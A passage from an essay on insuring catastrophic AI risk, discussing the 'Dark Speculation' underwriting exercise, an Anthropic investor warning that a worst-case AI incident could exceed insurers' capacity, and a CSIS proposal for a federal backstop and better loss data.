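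An earlier proposal, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), goes further by asking underwriters to estimate probabilities. One team would invent detailed catastrophe scenarios, and another would estimate their likelihood and the losses they would cause. The exercise is meant to uncover dangers that analysts have not yet imagined, and to reduce exaggerated fears by making people examine each step of a scenario. But underwriters' probabilities would be as hard to validate as anyone else's. Insurers have money at stake, which encourages care, but one that underestimates a one-in-1,000-year event can collect premiums for decades before the mistake becomes apparent.

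Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents, and that the industry collect the missing data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. These steps could help with disasters that cost billions of dollars. No insurer or government could cover the loss from an event that killed a tenth of humanity, so the only useful spending would be on preventing it or limiting the damage.
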